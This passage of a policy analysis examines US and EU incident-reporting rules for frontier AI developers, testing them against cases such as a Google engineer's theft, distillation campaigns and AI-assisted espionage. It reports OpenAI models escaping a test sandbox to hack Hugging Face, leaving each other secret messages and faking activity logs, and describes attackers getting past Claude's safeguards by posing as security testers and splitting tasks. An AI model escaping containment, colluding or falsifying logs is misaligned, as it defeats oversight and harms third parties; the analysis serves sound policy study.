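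The draft's reasoning on theft is less developed. It mentions theft only in that one sentence, as something the government might guard against once it had read about a model's dangerous abilities. Knowing that a model can help to make a biological weapon does tell officials which weights most need protection, but someone would still have to judge whether the developer's defences were strong enough and, if not, make the developer improve them. The rule set no standard for judging defences and gave BIS no power to require improvements. BIS could have sent back a description of a developer's defences because it was incomplete, but not because the defences were poor.

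The draft also did not provide for warning one developer about an attack on another. Because the answers would have been confidential, officials could not have used them to shame a careless company publicly. The remaining benefits were early preparation and better-informed policy, and both depended on what officials did with the answers.

The draft rule relied on companies' written answers alone, although the Act would have let BIS check them through inspections and sworn testimony. If a company had exaggerated its defences, BIS might not have noticed until someone broke in.

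### The survey of January 2024

Federal reporting had already begun. On January 26, 2024, two days before the order's 90-day deadline, BIS sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing, or planning to develop, potential dual-use foundation models. The survey covered the information the executive order required. Three days later, the White House said it had used the Defense Production Act to compel reports from developers of the most powerful systems, as Norman-Diamond (2024) reported for Fox News.

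Officials described the survey in different ways. Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *OpenAI and Other Tech Giants Will Have to Warn US Government* quotes Gina Raimondo, then Secretary of Commerce, as saying that companies would have to tell the government every time they trained a new large language model, and share the safety results. Her description was much broader than the order, which applied only above its thresholds. By September, BIS was calling the survey a pilot. Under the draft rule, companies that had fully answered the survey would have had to report only later changes.

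In October 2024, the Department of Commerce's *Commerce Marks One-Year Anniversary of Historic Biden-Harris Administration Executive Order on AI* (2024) said that developers had notified the department of their red-team results, their plans to train powerful models and the large clusters they possessed. The announcement did not say how many companies had answered, what the tests had found or whether the government had acted on the results. It also did not mention the defences around model weights, although the order required companies to report on them. Companies may have done so, but the omission makes it harder to cite the survey as evidence that reporting protects models from theft.

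BIS appears to have published no results from the survey. The Defense Production Act generally forbids it from disclosing what companies tell it in confidence. It might have been able to publish totals, such as the number of developers with a programme against disloyal staff, but with at most 15 companies above the thresholds, even totals could have helped readers guess which company gave which answer.

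The draft rule came more than seven months after the survey but cited no findings from it, though it might have been a good place to describe in general terms what BIS had learned. BIS cited manufacturers' own websites to show that they were using AI in military products, and a public count by the research group Epoch AI to support its statement that few if any models exceeded the training threshold. Its estimate of between zero and 15 companies was surprisingly wide for an agency that had just surveyed the industry, unless BIS kept it vague to protect the respondents.

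The survey is good evidence that the government could get leading developers to answer compulsory questions. But nobody outside the government and the companies can tell whether any developer improved its security because of the questions, or whether officials noticed a weakness they would otherwise have missed.

### Revocation and present status

After comments on the draft closed on October 11, 2024, the Biden administration had just over three months to finish the rule, but did not. President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, his first day in office, and the White House's *House Document 119-28* (2025) later gave Congress formal notice. IAPP's *Trump rescinds Biden's AI safety executive order* reported that the revocation halted the rulemaking and the existing requirement to submit safety test results.

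ARI's *Trump's Week One Actions on AI, What's Affected, and What Comes Next* explained that a general freeze on new regulations stopped the draft rule from advancing until the new administration had reviewed it. A second order directed officials to suspend or revoke any actions taken under Biden's order that did not support American dominance in AI. ARI thought the rule was unlikely to survive in its existing form.

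The Trump administration has since addressed some of the same problems differently, through Executive Order 14409, issued in June 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compares it with Biden's order. Under the new order, the government asks developers to let it examine certain models for up to 30 days before wider release. It selects models by testing their ability to carry out cyberattacks, rather than by the amount of computation used to train them. The order also provides for a clearinghouse for information on AI-related threats, which BIS's rule lacked. But developers can decline the reviews, and the Congressional Research Service warns that this could leave gaps. A compulsory federal system remains possible. The White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* directs the head of the Federal Communications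 Commission to open a proceeding on whether to adopt a national reporting standard that would override conflicting state laws.

BIS seems neither to have finalized the 2024 draft nor to have formally withdrawn it. AGORA, a database of AI laws, still lists it as proposed (*Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models*, 2024), though its copy of the text dates from November 2024. The draft places no duty on anyone. To revive it, a later administration would need a new presidential instruction or another legal basis to replace the revoked order, and would have to settle the dispute over whether the Defense Production Act authorizes such a rule.

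## What must AI developers report under the laws in force?

There is no federal rule, so frontier developers' reporting duties come from American states and the European Union. As of December 2026, two of these laws apply: California's SB 53, which took effect on January 1, 2026, and the EU's AI Act. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on January 1, 2027. All four laws require developers to report certain incidents, which the BIS draft did not. But the three state laws don't cover the theft of model weights unless it results in death or injury, and the EU mentions such theft in a clause that developers could read in two ways.

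### Who must report, and to whom

The state laws share most of their wording. *California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025) defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The amended RAISE Act (New York State Senate, 2026) and the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315, Illinois General Assembly) use the same threshold. All three count later fine-tuning towards the total, so a developer can't avoid them by treating one model's training as several small runs, as the BIS draft might have allowed.

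New York legislators passed a first version of the state's law in 2025 and then replaced it with one much closer to California's, which became law on March 27, 2026, according to LegiPlex's *New York Senate Bill S08828* (2026). Governor J.B. Pritzker signed the Illinois law on July 6, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

The EU's AI Act applies to providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". It presumes that a model is in this class if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a tenth of the American figure. A voluntary code of practice sets out how to comply, and the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is the part that covers security and incidents. The independent experts who led its drafting assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have these duties. They warned that hundreds of models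 could pass the threshold within a few years, and urged the Commission to update it or use other measures.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that developers that follow the Code are presumed to comply with the Act. Developers that don't sign the Code must still report serious incidents, but they have to show their compliance in another way.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and Code |
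|---|---|---|---|---|
| In effect | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; audits from 2028 | Duties since August 2, 2025; fines since August 2, 2026 |
| Who must report incidents | Developers of models above 10<sup>26</sup> operations | Same | Same | Providers of models with systemic risk, presumed above 10<sup>25</sup> operations |
| When weight theft counts | If it "results in death or bodily injury" | Same | Same | If the model's "involvement" led to the breach |
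| Deadline | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from a determination or reasonable belief | 72 hours from a reasonable belief | 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach; 2 to 15 days for other incidents |
| Recipient | Governor's Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and Attorney General | EU AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities |
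| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Every frontier developer must report incidents, but the three states can fine only a "large frontier developer", meaning one with annual revenue above $500 million. A start-up with rich investors but less revenue than that could train a model above the threshold, lose the weights through poor security and pay no fine under these laws for failing to report the loss, even if the loss led to someone's death.

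The EU's maximum fine is much larger. For a developer with a worldwide turnover of €10 billion, it would be €300 million. The Commission could impose it for breaking the Act, but not for departing from the voluntary Code.

### What goes into a report

In California, a developer reporting an incident must give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies as reportable, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it was associated with internal use of the model. The developer does not have to explain how an attacker got in, which is what other developers would most need to know. New York and Illinois require much the same. Officials could ask for more, but the laws don't specifically require the developer to answer.

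The EU asks for much more. Under the Code, the first report covers the chain of events that led to the incident, the harm, the developer's response and any action it recommends to the authorities. The developer updates the report at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved. A final report is due within 60 days of the resolution and must include an analysis of the root cause and any relevant patterns, such as near misses. If one developer found that an intruder had used a flaw in widely used software, the AI Office would probably have enough information to warn the others, but the chapter's reporting section doesn't require it to do so.

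The laws also require developers to disclose some information when nothing has gone wrong. Large frontier developers must publish a framework describing how they manage catastrophic risks, including how they protect unreleased model weights from outsiders and insiders. In Illinois this duty starts in 2028. California requires developers to describe how they "approach" these subjects, while New York requires them to describe "in detail" how they "handle" them. The difference may be small, because both states let developers remove details that would endanger their cybersecurity.

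In all three states, large developers also send officials, normally every three months, a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. These summaries could alert officials to a dangerous model before its release, but they cover what the model might do inside the company, not who might steal it.

None of the state laws requires notice of a planned training run or a large computing cluster, the two triggers in the BIS draft. The EU AI Act comes closer, because Article 52 requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the computing threshold or learning that it will cross it. EU officials can therefore know about a model while it is still in training, whereas California officials may learn of it only from a summary of its internal use or from the documents that accompany its release.

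New York and Illinois also require large developers to file a statement naming their owners, every two years in New York and every year in Illinois. A private company must list everyone with a stake of 5 percent or more, which might reveal a foreign state's investment. For a publicly traded company the threshold is 50 percent, so a foreign government could own a tenth of the company without appearing on the statement.

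### A theft that injures nobody

Suppose that on March 1, 2027, a large frontier developer discovers that a foreign intelligence service has copied the weights of its best model. The developer does business in all three states and in Europe, and it follows the EU's Code. The thieves have not yet used the model, and nobody has been harmed.

In California the developer has to report a "critical safety incident", which the statute defines as any of four things:

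- "unauthorized access to, modification of, or exfiltration of, the model weights" that "results in death or bodily injury";
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a model's use of deception against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

The clause on weights describes this theft, but it applies only when death or injury results, and the theft has caused neither. The clauses on loss of control and deception do not apply either, because they concern a model's behaviour, and here the model has done nothing.

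The clause on catastrophic risk does not cover human spies copying a model's weights. It covers death or serious injury to more than 50 people and property losses above $1 billion, and it counts intangible property, which could include model weights. But the loss has to come from an incident in which a frontier model helps to make a weapon of mass destruction, evades control, or carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight.

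The answer might change if the spies had an AI agent carry out the theft on its own. If the agent ran on a frontier model, an official could argue that the theft fell within the clause. The developer could reply that it still had its weights and had lost only their secrecy. A fall in its share price wouldn't count towards the $1 billion, because the statute expressly excludes loss of equity value.

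New York and Illinois copied all four definitions almost word for word, so the developer would have nothing to report there either. Their 72-hour deadline improves on California's 15 days, but it applies only to reportable incidents.

California also has a 24-hour rule for emergencies, which the other two states adopted. It applies when "a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury". Under the clause on weights, a theft of weights does not become a critical safety incident until it has killed or injured someone. Read literally, the rule would not require a developer to warn the police even if it learned that the thieves planned to use the model in an attack the next day. Most developers would surely call anyway, and a court might read the words more generously, but an emergency rule shouldn't depend on either.

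The theft could become reportable later. Suppose that in August criminals use the stolen model to help disable a hospital's computers, and a patient dies. The developer would have to report the theft, but only after discovering that a stolen copy of its model had contributed to the death. Discovering this may be difficult, because the thieves run the copy on their own machines, where the developer can't see the requests.

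| | Report due if the developer finds the theft on March 1 and nobody has been hurt | Report due if it learns on September 1 that the theft led to a death |
|---|---|---|
| California | None | September 16 |
| New York | None | September 4 |
| Illinois | None | September 4 |
| EU Code | March 6, on the more natural reading | Already due in March |

By September the thieves would have had the model for at least six months, and warning other developers about how the break-in happened would probably do little good.

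A government could also learn of a theft of model weights in other ways. California and Illinois protect certain employees who tell the state attorney general or a federal authority about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. A security engineer who believed that the stolen model could help someone make a biological weapon might qualify. A large developer could also promise in its framework to tell the government about any theft of weights. All three states can fine a large developer for failing to follow its own framework, so it would risk a fine if it broke that promise, but it could avoid this risk by leaving the promise out.

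### How injury became a condition

California's legislators narrowed the law. In September 2025, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) listed changes made to meet opponents' concerns. One limited certain kinds of critical safety incident "to those that actually result in harm", and another cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

The law's chapter on whistleblowers keeps some broader wording, under which a theft of weights also counts if it results in "damage to, or loss of, property". But that definition only helps determine which employees the chapter protects, and does not create a duty to report.

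New York's change was larger. The 2025 version, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), counted "theft, misappropriation, malicious use, inadvertent release, unauthorized access, or escape" of model weights as a safety incident if the event gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", even if nobody was hurt. Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Developers would have had 72 hours to report to the attorney general and the state's homeland security division, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

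The 2025 text would probably have covered the theft on March 1. A developer could still have argued that its model wasn't dangerous enough for the theft to increase the risk of critical harm. That would have been hard to argue if the developer's own tests showed that the model could help with weapons or major cyberattacks, and those are the models whose theft matters most. The 2025 text also listed "unauthorized use of a frontier model", which might have covered some cases of misuse and distillation, but the amended law has no equivalent.

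New York may be able to restore some of this reporting without new legislation. The amended act allows the new office to "consider additional reporting or publication requirements" that would help safety and transparency. The office could try to require reports of thefts that injure nobody. A developer might then sue, arguing that the legislature had deliberately removed such thefts from the reporting requirement, and it is hard to say who would win.

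### Does the EU's Code cover the same theft?

The Code comes much closer to covering it. Signatories have five days to report "a serious cybersecurity breach, including the (self-)exfiltration of model weights and cyberattacks". The brackets mean that this covers both *self-exfiltration*, in which a model copies its own weights out of the company, and *exfiltration*, which naturally means someone else taking them. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by the law firm act legal, lists the exfiltration of model weights as reportable within five days.

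However, the deadline applies only "if the involvement of their model (directly or indirectly) led to" the breach. This condition fits a model that escapes or attacks another company. It fits theft by spies less well, because the stolen model had no part in the break-in. The Code's requirements for the final report raise the same problem. The developer must describe the model outputs that led to the incident and the inputs that produced them, but a stolen model may have produced no relevant output.

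The Code's glossary also gives the AI Act's definitions priority over any competing interpretation. Article 3 of the Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that leads to death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights. A developer that wanted to stay silent could argue that a model theft that caused no further harm meets none of these conditions. The best counterargument would be that losing control of a model worth billions is serious harm to property.

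The stronger reading is still that signatories must report the theft. If the Code covered only models that exfiltrate themselves, the drafters would have had no reason to put "self" in brackets. They also included "indirectly", and asked readers to interpret the chapter in light of its purpose, which is to assess and reduce systemic risks. A hostile state obtaining a frontier model through espionage would seem to be such a risk. But because the duty depends on brackets and a statement of purpose, signatories may delay reporting while their lawyers discuss it, and the deadline is only five days. The AI Office could resolve the question with brief guidance.

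The EU also differs from the states in the security it requires before any theft. CSET lists cyber and physical security among the Act's four main obligations for the most advanced models. The Code's glossary describes "non-state external threats" as roughly ten experienced professionals working for several months with up to €1 million, which is almost exactly the attacker that RAND's SL3 defences should stop. A foreign intelligence service can do much more, so a developer might defend its model well against criminals and still have to report a theft.

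### The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026

No publicly known theft of a frontier model's weights has tested these definitions. The closest test of California's reporting trigger was an accident that involved no foreign adversary or criminal. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with the safeguards that normally stop them switched off. The models escaped their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models and tools. According to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the models had reasoned that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test.

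Hugging Face detected the intrusion and stopped it without knowing who was responsible. Days later, OpenAI connected the attack to its own test. The public learned of the break-in from Hugging Face, which announced it on July 16. OpenAI followed with a public statement on July 21, according to a background paper by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. OpenAI also told law enforcement and other authorities, a spokesperson told Bloomberg, but SB 53 had not required it to.

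Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, told a state Assembly hearing on August 10 that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. He was plainly right about most of the definition. OpenAI had lost control of its models, but nobody had died or been physically injured. The models had carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, but no one has suggested that the damage came anywhere near $1 billion.

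It is harder to judge whether the clause on deception applies. The law excludes deception only in an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". OpenAI's test was designed to elicit hacking, and nobody had asked the models to deceive OpenAI or to leave the test environment. The exclusion is therefore narrower than KQED reports when it says that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

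Evidence of deception emerged in late August, when the research organisations METR and Redwood Research published their investigation. About 1,200 of OpenAI's agents had found a place where agents left each other secret messages, and some 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face. Agents had also faked parts of their own activity logs. That sounds a lot like using deceptive techniques to get around a developer's monitoring. The state would still have had to find that the conduct showed a "materially increased catastrophic risk", and reasonable people could disagree about that. Snow testified before the findings were published, and Mission Local's later account gives no sign that his office reconsidered.

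A spokesperson for the office defended the narrow trigger, telling Mission Local that the law was never meant to make AI companies report all their cybersecurity incidents. That concern is fair, because large technology companies constantly face attempted intrusions, and a small office that received a report on each one might miss the few that mattered. But it isn't a good argument against naming the theft of weights, since a successful theft of a frontier model should be rare and is always serious. New York's 2025 text shows that legislators can list particular events and still filter out trivial ones. It would probably have covered the Hugging Face break-in too, since it named autonomous behaviour that no user had requested and critical failures of technical controls.

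With wider wording alone, California would not have learned of the incident much sooner. OpenAI knew of its role by July 21 at the latest. If it learned that day, a 15-day deadline would have let it wait until August 5, two weeks after its role became public. A 72-hour deadline would have helped more, although OpenAI and the state might have disagreed about when the period began. OpenAI acknowledged detecting irregular activity as early as May. The outside investigators examined only June 26 to July 13 and had agreed not to assess how well the company handled the incident.

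The EU's Code fits this case better than it fits the theft by spies, because its wording about a model's "involvement" directly describes a cyberattack by a developer's own model. A signatory would have had five days to report the attack after becoming aware of its model's role. The developer's best defence would be that the AI Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. According to KQED, OpenAI's statement mentioned both GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model that the company had not yet released. The defence would be stronger for the unreleased model.

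### Pressure to widen the trigger

OpenAI's leaders had opposed SB 1047, the stricter California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. *OpenAI Asks California to Strengthen SB 53* (Goryachev, 2026) says that the company made its request on August 22 and that the request covered cybersecurity rules as well as monitoring. Such changes might have prevented the July incident or exposed it earlier. They wouldn't necessarily make a theft by spies reportable, because the state could adopt them without changing the words "death or bodily injury".

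Newsom's spokesperson replied to critics that legislators had designed SB 53 so that the state could update it as threats changed. The statute requires an annual review of who counts as a frontier developer and which models count as frontier models, but the review does not cover the definition of a critical safety incident, so changing that definition would take a new law. In November 2026, the same month the state proposed wider incident reporting, the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* also argued that California will need to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

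Nobody outside the state government seems to know how many reports California has received. The reporting page run by Cal OES, the Office of Emergency Services, accepts incident reports from developers and the public but gives no count. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

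If the first of the anonymised summaries due from 2027 lists few incidents or none, developers may have had few or no serious incidents, failed to report them, or not been legally required to report them. For example, the summary would omit a theft of model weights that hurt no one, even if every developer had obeyed the law.

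## Which attacks would reporting have caught, and which lie beyond its reach?

No theft of a frontier model's weights is publicly known. In the attacks on record, an employee copied research secrets, spies and criminals used a model to break into other organisations, and companies trained their own models on the outputs of a rival's model. These attacks are not a fair sample, because they include only those that someone noticed and made public, and companies sometimes keep quiet, as OpenAI did about an intrusion in 2023. But enough is known about them to work out when a report would have arrived and who could have used it.

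### The Google engineer

Google hired Linwei Ding in 2019 to work on the software that runs its AI data centres. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), he uploaded more than 1,000 confidential files to a personal account between May 2022 and May 2023. He copied text into a note-taking program on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded those, which helped him avoid immediate detection. The government counted 105 of the documents as trade secrets, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm*. These documents described Google's chips and the software that joins thousands of them into one supercomputer, but did not include model weights.

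Google first noticed Ding's uploads in December 2023, when he uploaded more files while in China. He told an investigator on December 8 that he wanted a record of his own work, and he signed a statement that he had deleted everything. Google apparently did not search his earlier uploads until December 29, after it learned that he had presented himself at a Beijing investor conference as the head of a Chinese start-up. That was 587 days after his first upload. Google's systems had logged employees' file transfers throughout, so an earlier search would probably have found the evidence.

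No AI law was in force to require Google to report Ding's theft. Today's laws wouldn't require it either, since he took no model weights and didn't use a model to commit the theft.

If a law had required companies to report stolen research secrets within 15 days, the period California's law allows, Google's report would have been due on January 13, 2024. Ding had a one-way ticket to Beijing for January 7, so a company that waited until the last day would have reported the theft almost a week after his flight. In fact, the FBI searched his home on January 6, so someone evidently told the government well before that deadline. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) notes that Google said it cooperated with law enforcement.

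A report on December 8 might have achieved more. Ding downloaded the stolen files to his own computer later that month, less than two weeks before he resigned, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. But Google then knew only about the latest uploads and had an innocent explanation for them. Few companies would call that an incident. A periodic report might have worked better if Google had been required to explain in it what it does when it catches an employee uploading files, including whether it checks what else the employee has uploaded. Whoever answered might have noticed the gap. That is speculation, but reporting could not plausibly have exposed this theft much earlier in any other way.

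The courts have had trouble deciding whether a foreign adversary was involved. In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding of economic espionage and of stealing trade secrets. In August the judge threw out the espionage convictions because the prosecution had not shown that Ding knew or intended that his conduct would benefit China's government. He then sentenced Ding to a day less than 12 months in prison, as NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding* reported. The government is appealing, and in October it sanctioned five Chinese companies connected to him, according to the Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). A security team can't determine in 72 hours whether a thief meant to help a foreign state if an 11-day trial can't settle the question, so a reporting trigger should depend on what the thief took rather than on whom the thief worked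 for.

### The espionage campaign that used Claude

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed that a group was using Claude to break into organisations. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) attributes the campaign to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the hands-on work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps.

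The attackers got past Claude's safeguards by claiming to work for legitimate security firms testing their clients' defences. They also split each attack into small tasks that looked harmless on their own. Anthropic caught them because the activity went on for so long. Over the next ten days it banned accounts, warned affected organisations and contacted the authorities. The public learned of the campaign in November.

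The EU's reporting duties had begun six weeks before Anthropic noticed the campaign. They probably covered it, because a model's involvement clearly led to the breaches, but the Commission could not yet impose fines. California's law was not yet in force and would not have applied anyway, since nobody has suggested that the break-ins killed anyone or caused close to $1 billion in damage.

The Code's five-day deadline would have brought a first report halfway through Anthropic's own investigation. That would have been too late for some victims. In Anthropic's examples, Claude needed one to four hours to find and exploit a flaw, and two to six hours to copy a database and sort its contents. The human operators spent at most 30 minutes on the two steps together. Even allowing for the steps in between, an attacker working at that speed could break into a network, take data and leave within a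 day or so.

Reporting could have helped organisations that the group hadn't yet reached. It could also have helped other developers, because a false claim to be a security tester might fool their models too, and Anthropic could see only what the group did with Claude. But Anthropic says it did tell the authorities and industry partners, so a legal duty would have changed little here, except perhaps how quickly it told them. A duty would have made more difference at a company that noticed the same activity and closed the accounts without telling anyone.

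### The distillation campaigns

Distillation happens on a much larger scale. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of these, Moonshot AI for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000.

That is an average of roughly 690 exchanges per account, which is not much for someone who uses a model at work every day. A single request also usually looks harmless. Anthropic found the campaigns by looking across accounts for similar prompts, shared payment methods and coordinated timing. It traced some of the traffic to particular researchers at DeepSeek. Other companies that had seen the same behaviour on their own platforms confirmed some of its findings.

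Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, so its account deserves some caution. The US government has since made a similar accusation. In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) named six Chinese companies and said they had copied from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The advisory is careless in places. It says DeepSeek copied GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 between late 2024 and mid-2025, before either model was released. But the agencies accuse all three of the companies that Anthropic had named in February.

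None of the laws in force clearly requires a developer to report distillation, because whoever copies the model never accesses its weights, no one is injured, and the model only answers questions.

Yet of all these attacks, reports to government would probably help most against distillation. The campaigns last for months, so even a 15-day deadline is quick enough. The agencies also say that distillers spread their work over several providers so that no single one sees the whole pattern. As a hypothetical example, suppose each developer investigates any payment card that pays for more than 50 accounts. A distiller that uses one card for 40 accounts at each of four developers would never trigger an investigation, but an office that received the payment details from all four would see 160 accounts on one card. The agencies recommend this kind of sharing between developers, cloud companies and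 the services that resell access to models.

But the campaigns continued after Anthropic disclosed them. Moonshot alone ran more than 23 million exchanges between May and July 2026, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data*. That is nearly seven times the figure Anthropic gave for Moonshot in February, though the periods may differ and Anthropic may have become better at detecting the traffic. Distillers replace banned accounts quickly, and one network of resellers ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. So a warning about particular accounts is out of date almost immediately. A shared record of payment methods, resellers and prompt styles should stay useful for longer, but the official advisory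 came six or seven months after Anthropic's disclosure.

### Criminals with a stolen key

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes several criminal groups that the company suspects of links to ShinyHunters, a collective that steals data and threatens to publish it unless the victim pays. One of them downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and automatically searched them for passwords and access keys that programmers had left in the code. Others took more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider, including millions of payment card records, and got into an airline's systems holding tens of millions of passenger records. In one case, a criminal used a single stolen access token to gain full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours.

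Anthropic discovered Claude's role in these attacks, but its report doesn't make clear whether the company or the victims noticed the break-ins first. The state laws would not have required a report, because the known damage was to data and money and fell well below their thresholds. The EU's Code might have required one for any break-in that counted as a serious cybersecurity breach. Some victims probably had their own duties under data protection law, but those concern the stolen data rather than the AI model.

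Most important for reporting, the criminals also stole AI access keys from companies they had broken into. They used one of these keys for about three weeks to attack other organisations, with the activity charged to somebody else's account. To the developer, this looks at first like a paying customer behaving oddly. The useful report here would have come from the company that lost the key and gone to the developer, who could have cancelled the key in minutes. AI reporting laws require developers to tell the state what they know, but they don't require anyone to report to the developer.

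A duty to report every case of misuse would produce too many reports. Anthropic says that it banned 832 accounts for breaking its rules on cyberattacks between March 2025 and March 2026. Reports of those bans, from one developer and for one kind of misuse, would nearly fill the office that O'Brien and colleagues costed, which would handle at most 1,000 reports a year. A reporting requirement for misuse has to cover only the few cases that other developers or defenders could learn from.

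| Case | Scale | Who noticed first | Did an AI law require a report? | What an earlier report could have changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google engineer, 2022–23 | More than 1,000 files | Google, 587 days after the first upload | No, and today's laws would not either | Little after discovery; questions about monitoring might have exposed it sooner |
| Espionage using Claude, 2025 | About 30 targets, a handful of break-ins | Anthropic | Probably in the EU; not in the US | Warned other developers and targets not yet attacked |
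| Distillation, disclosed 2026 | More than 16 million exchanges by February | Anthropic, partly confirmed by other companies | Not clearly | Let developers combine evidence while the campaigns were running |
| ShinyHunters affiliates, 2025–26 | Terabytes of data; thousands of organisations affected | Anthropic found Claude's role; unclear who noticed the break-ins | Not in the US; possibly in the EU | Little, unless the victim had told the developer about the stolen key |

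In every case where it is clear who noticed the attack first, it was a company, and the government learned of the attack from that company or together with it. Reporting can speed up what happens after a company notices, but it would not have shortened the 587 days during which Google had the evidence and did not look at it.

### Models built abroad

All these cases involved an American company that could have filed a report. If a hostile state trains its own model, there is no such company, and the BIS draft would not have covered the model. The EU's law covers foreign companies that offer their models in Europe, but it can't do much about a model that a government keeps for its own intelligence service.

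American developers sometimes learn about foreign models indirectly. Anthropic detected MiniMax's distillation campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training, so it could see which abilities the company was trying to copy. According to Free Press Journal, Moonshot also passed its customers' requests to Claude without telling the customers, including one from a user Anthropic thought was probably connected to the Chinese military. If developers had to report distillation, officials would get some advance notice of what foreign models would soon be able to do, but only as long as foreign developers kept copying and kept getting caught.

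BIS also tried to reach foreign developers through the computers they rent. In January 2024 it proposed that American cloud companies check the identity of their foreign customers and report any who used their machines to train a large AI model that could help with malicious cyber activity. BIS appears never to have issued a final rule. The instruction to cover AI training came from Executive Order 14110 and ended when that order was revoked. The identity checks were based on a January 2021 order, which the revocation did not affect.

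The proposal had a sensible target, since a Chinese company that can't buy the best chips may still be able to rent them. But a developer could have avoided it by using its own chips, renting from a cloud company outside American control, or renting through a front company. MiniMax allegedly ran its reselling service through an undisclosed shell company, and a developer willing to do that for access to Claude would presumably do it for a training run, which is worth far more.

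### How long does securing a closed model delay an attacker?

An attacker who can't steal a closed model can wait for an equally good open-weight model. In December 2026, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* by the researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. In October, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* by the research group Epoch AI found a longer gap for cybersecurity.

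These figures put a rough limit on what good security buys. Let *r* be the time between a model's completion and its release, *g* the time from its release until an equally good open-weight model appears, and *t* the time between completion and theft. The thief then has the ability earlier than everyone who waits by

*r* + *g* − *t*.

The table assumes that the developer holds the model back for two months before release, an invented figure, and that the gap in cybersecurity is 6.5 months.

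| When the thief copies the weights | Head start with a 3-month gap | Head start with a 6.5-month gap |
|---|---|---|
| On completion | 5 months | 8.5 months |
| On the day of release | 3 months | 6.5 months |
| Three months after release | None | 3.5 months |

The weights are therefore most worth protecting before release, when the public knows least about them. Within months, they become much less valuable to a thief. If a report leads a developer to improve its defences, the improvements will usually protect its next model rather than the one in the report, because better defences take months to build.

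The benefit recurs with each new model. If closed models stay well defended, attackers who depend on open-weight models remain three to seven months behind indefinitely, and defenders get that long to prepare for each new ability. The short delay also leaves criminal gangs little reason to attempt a theft, because breaking into a developer at SL3 is difficult and expensive, and a model of similar ability will soon be free. An intelligence service may still find theft worthwhile, since a few months can matter a great deal to it and the developer may have an unreleased model much better than any it has released.

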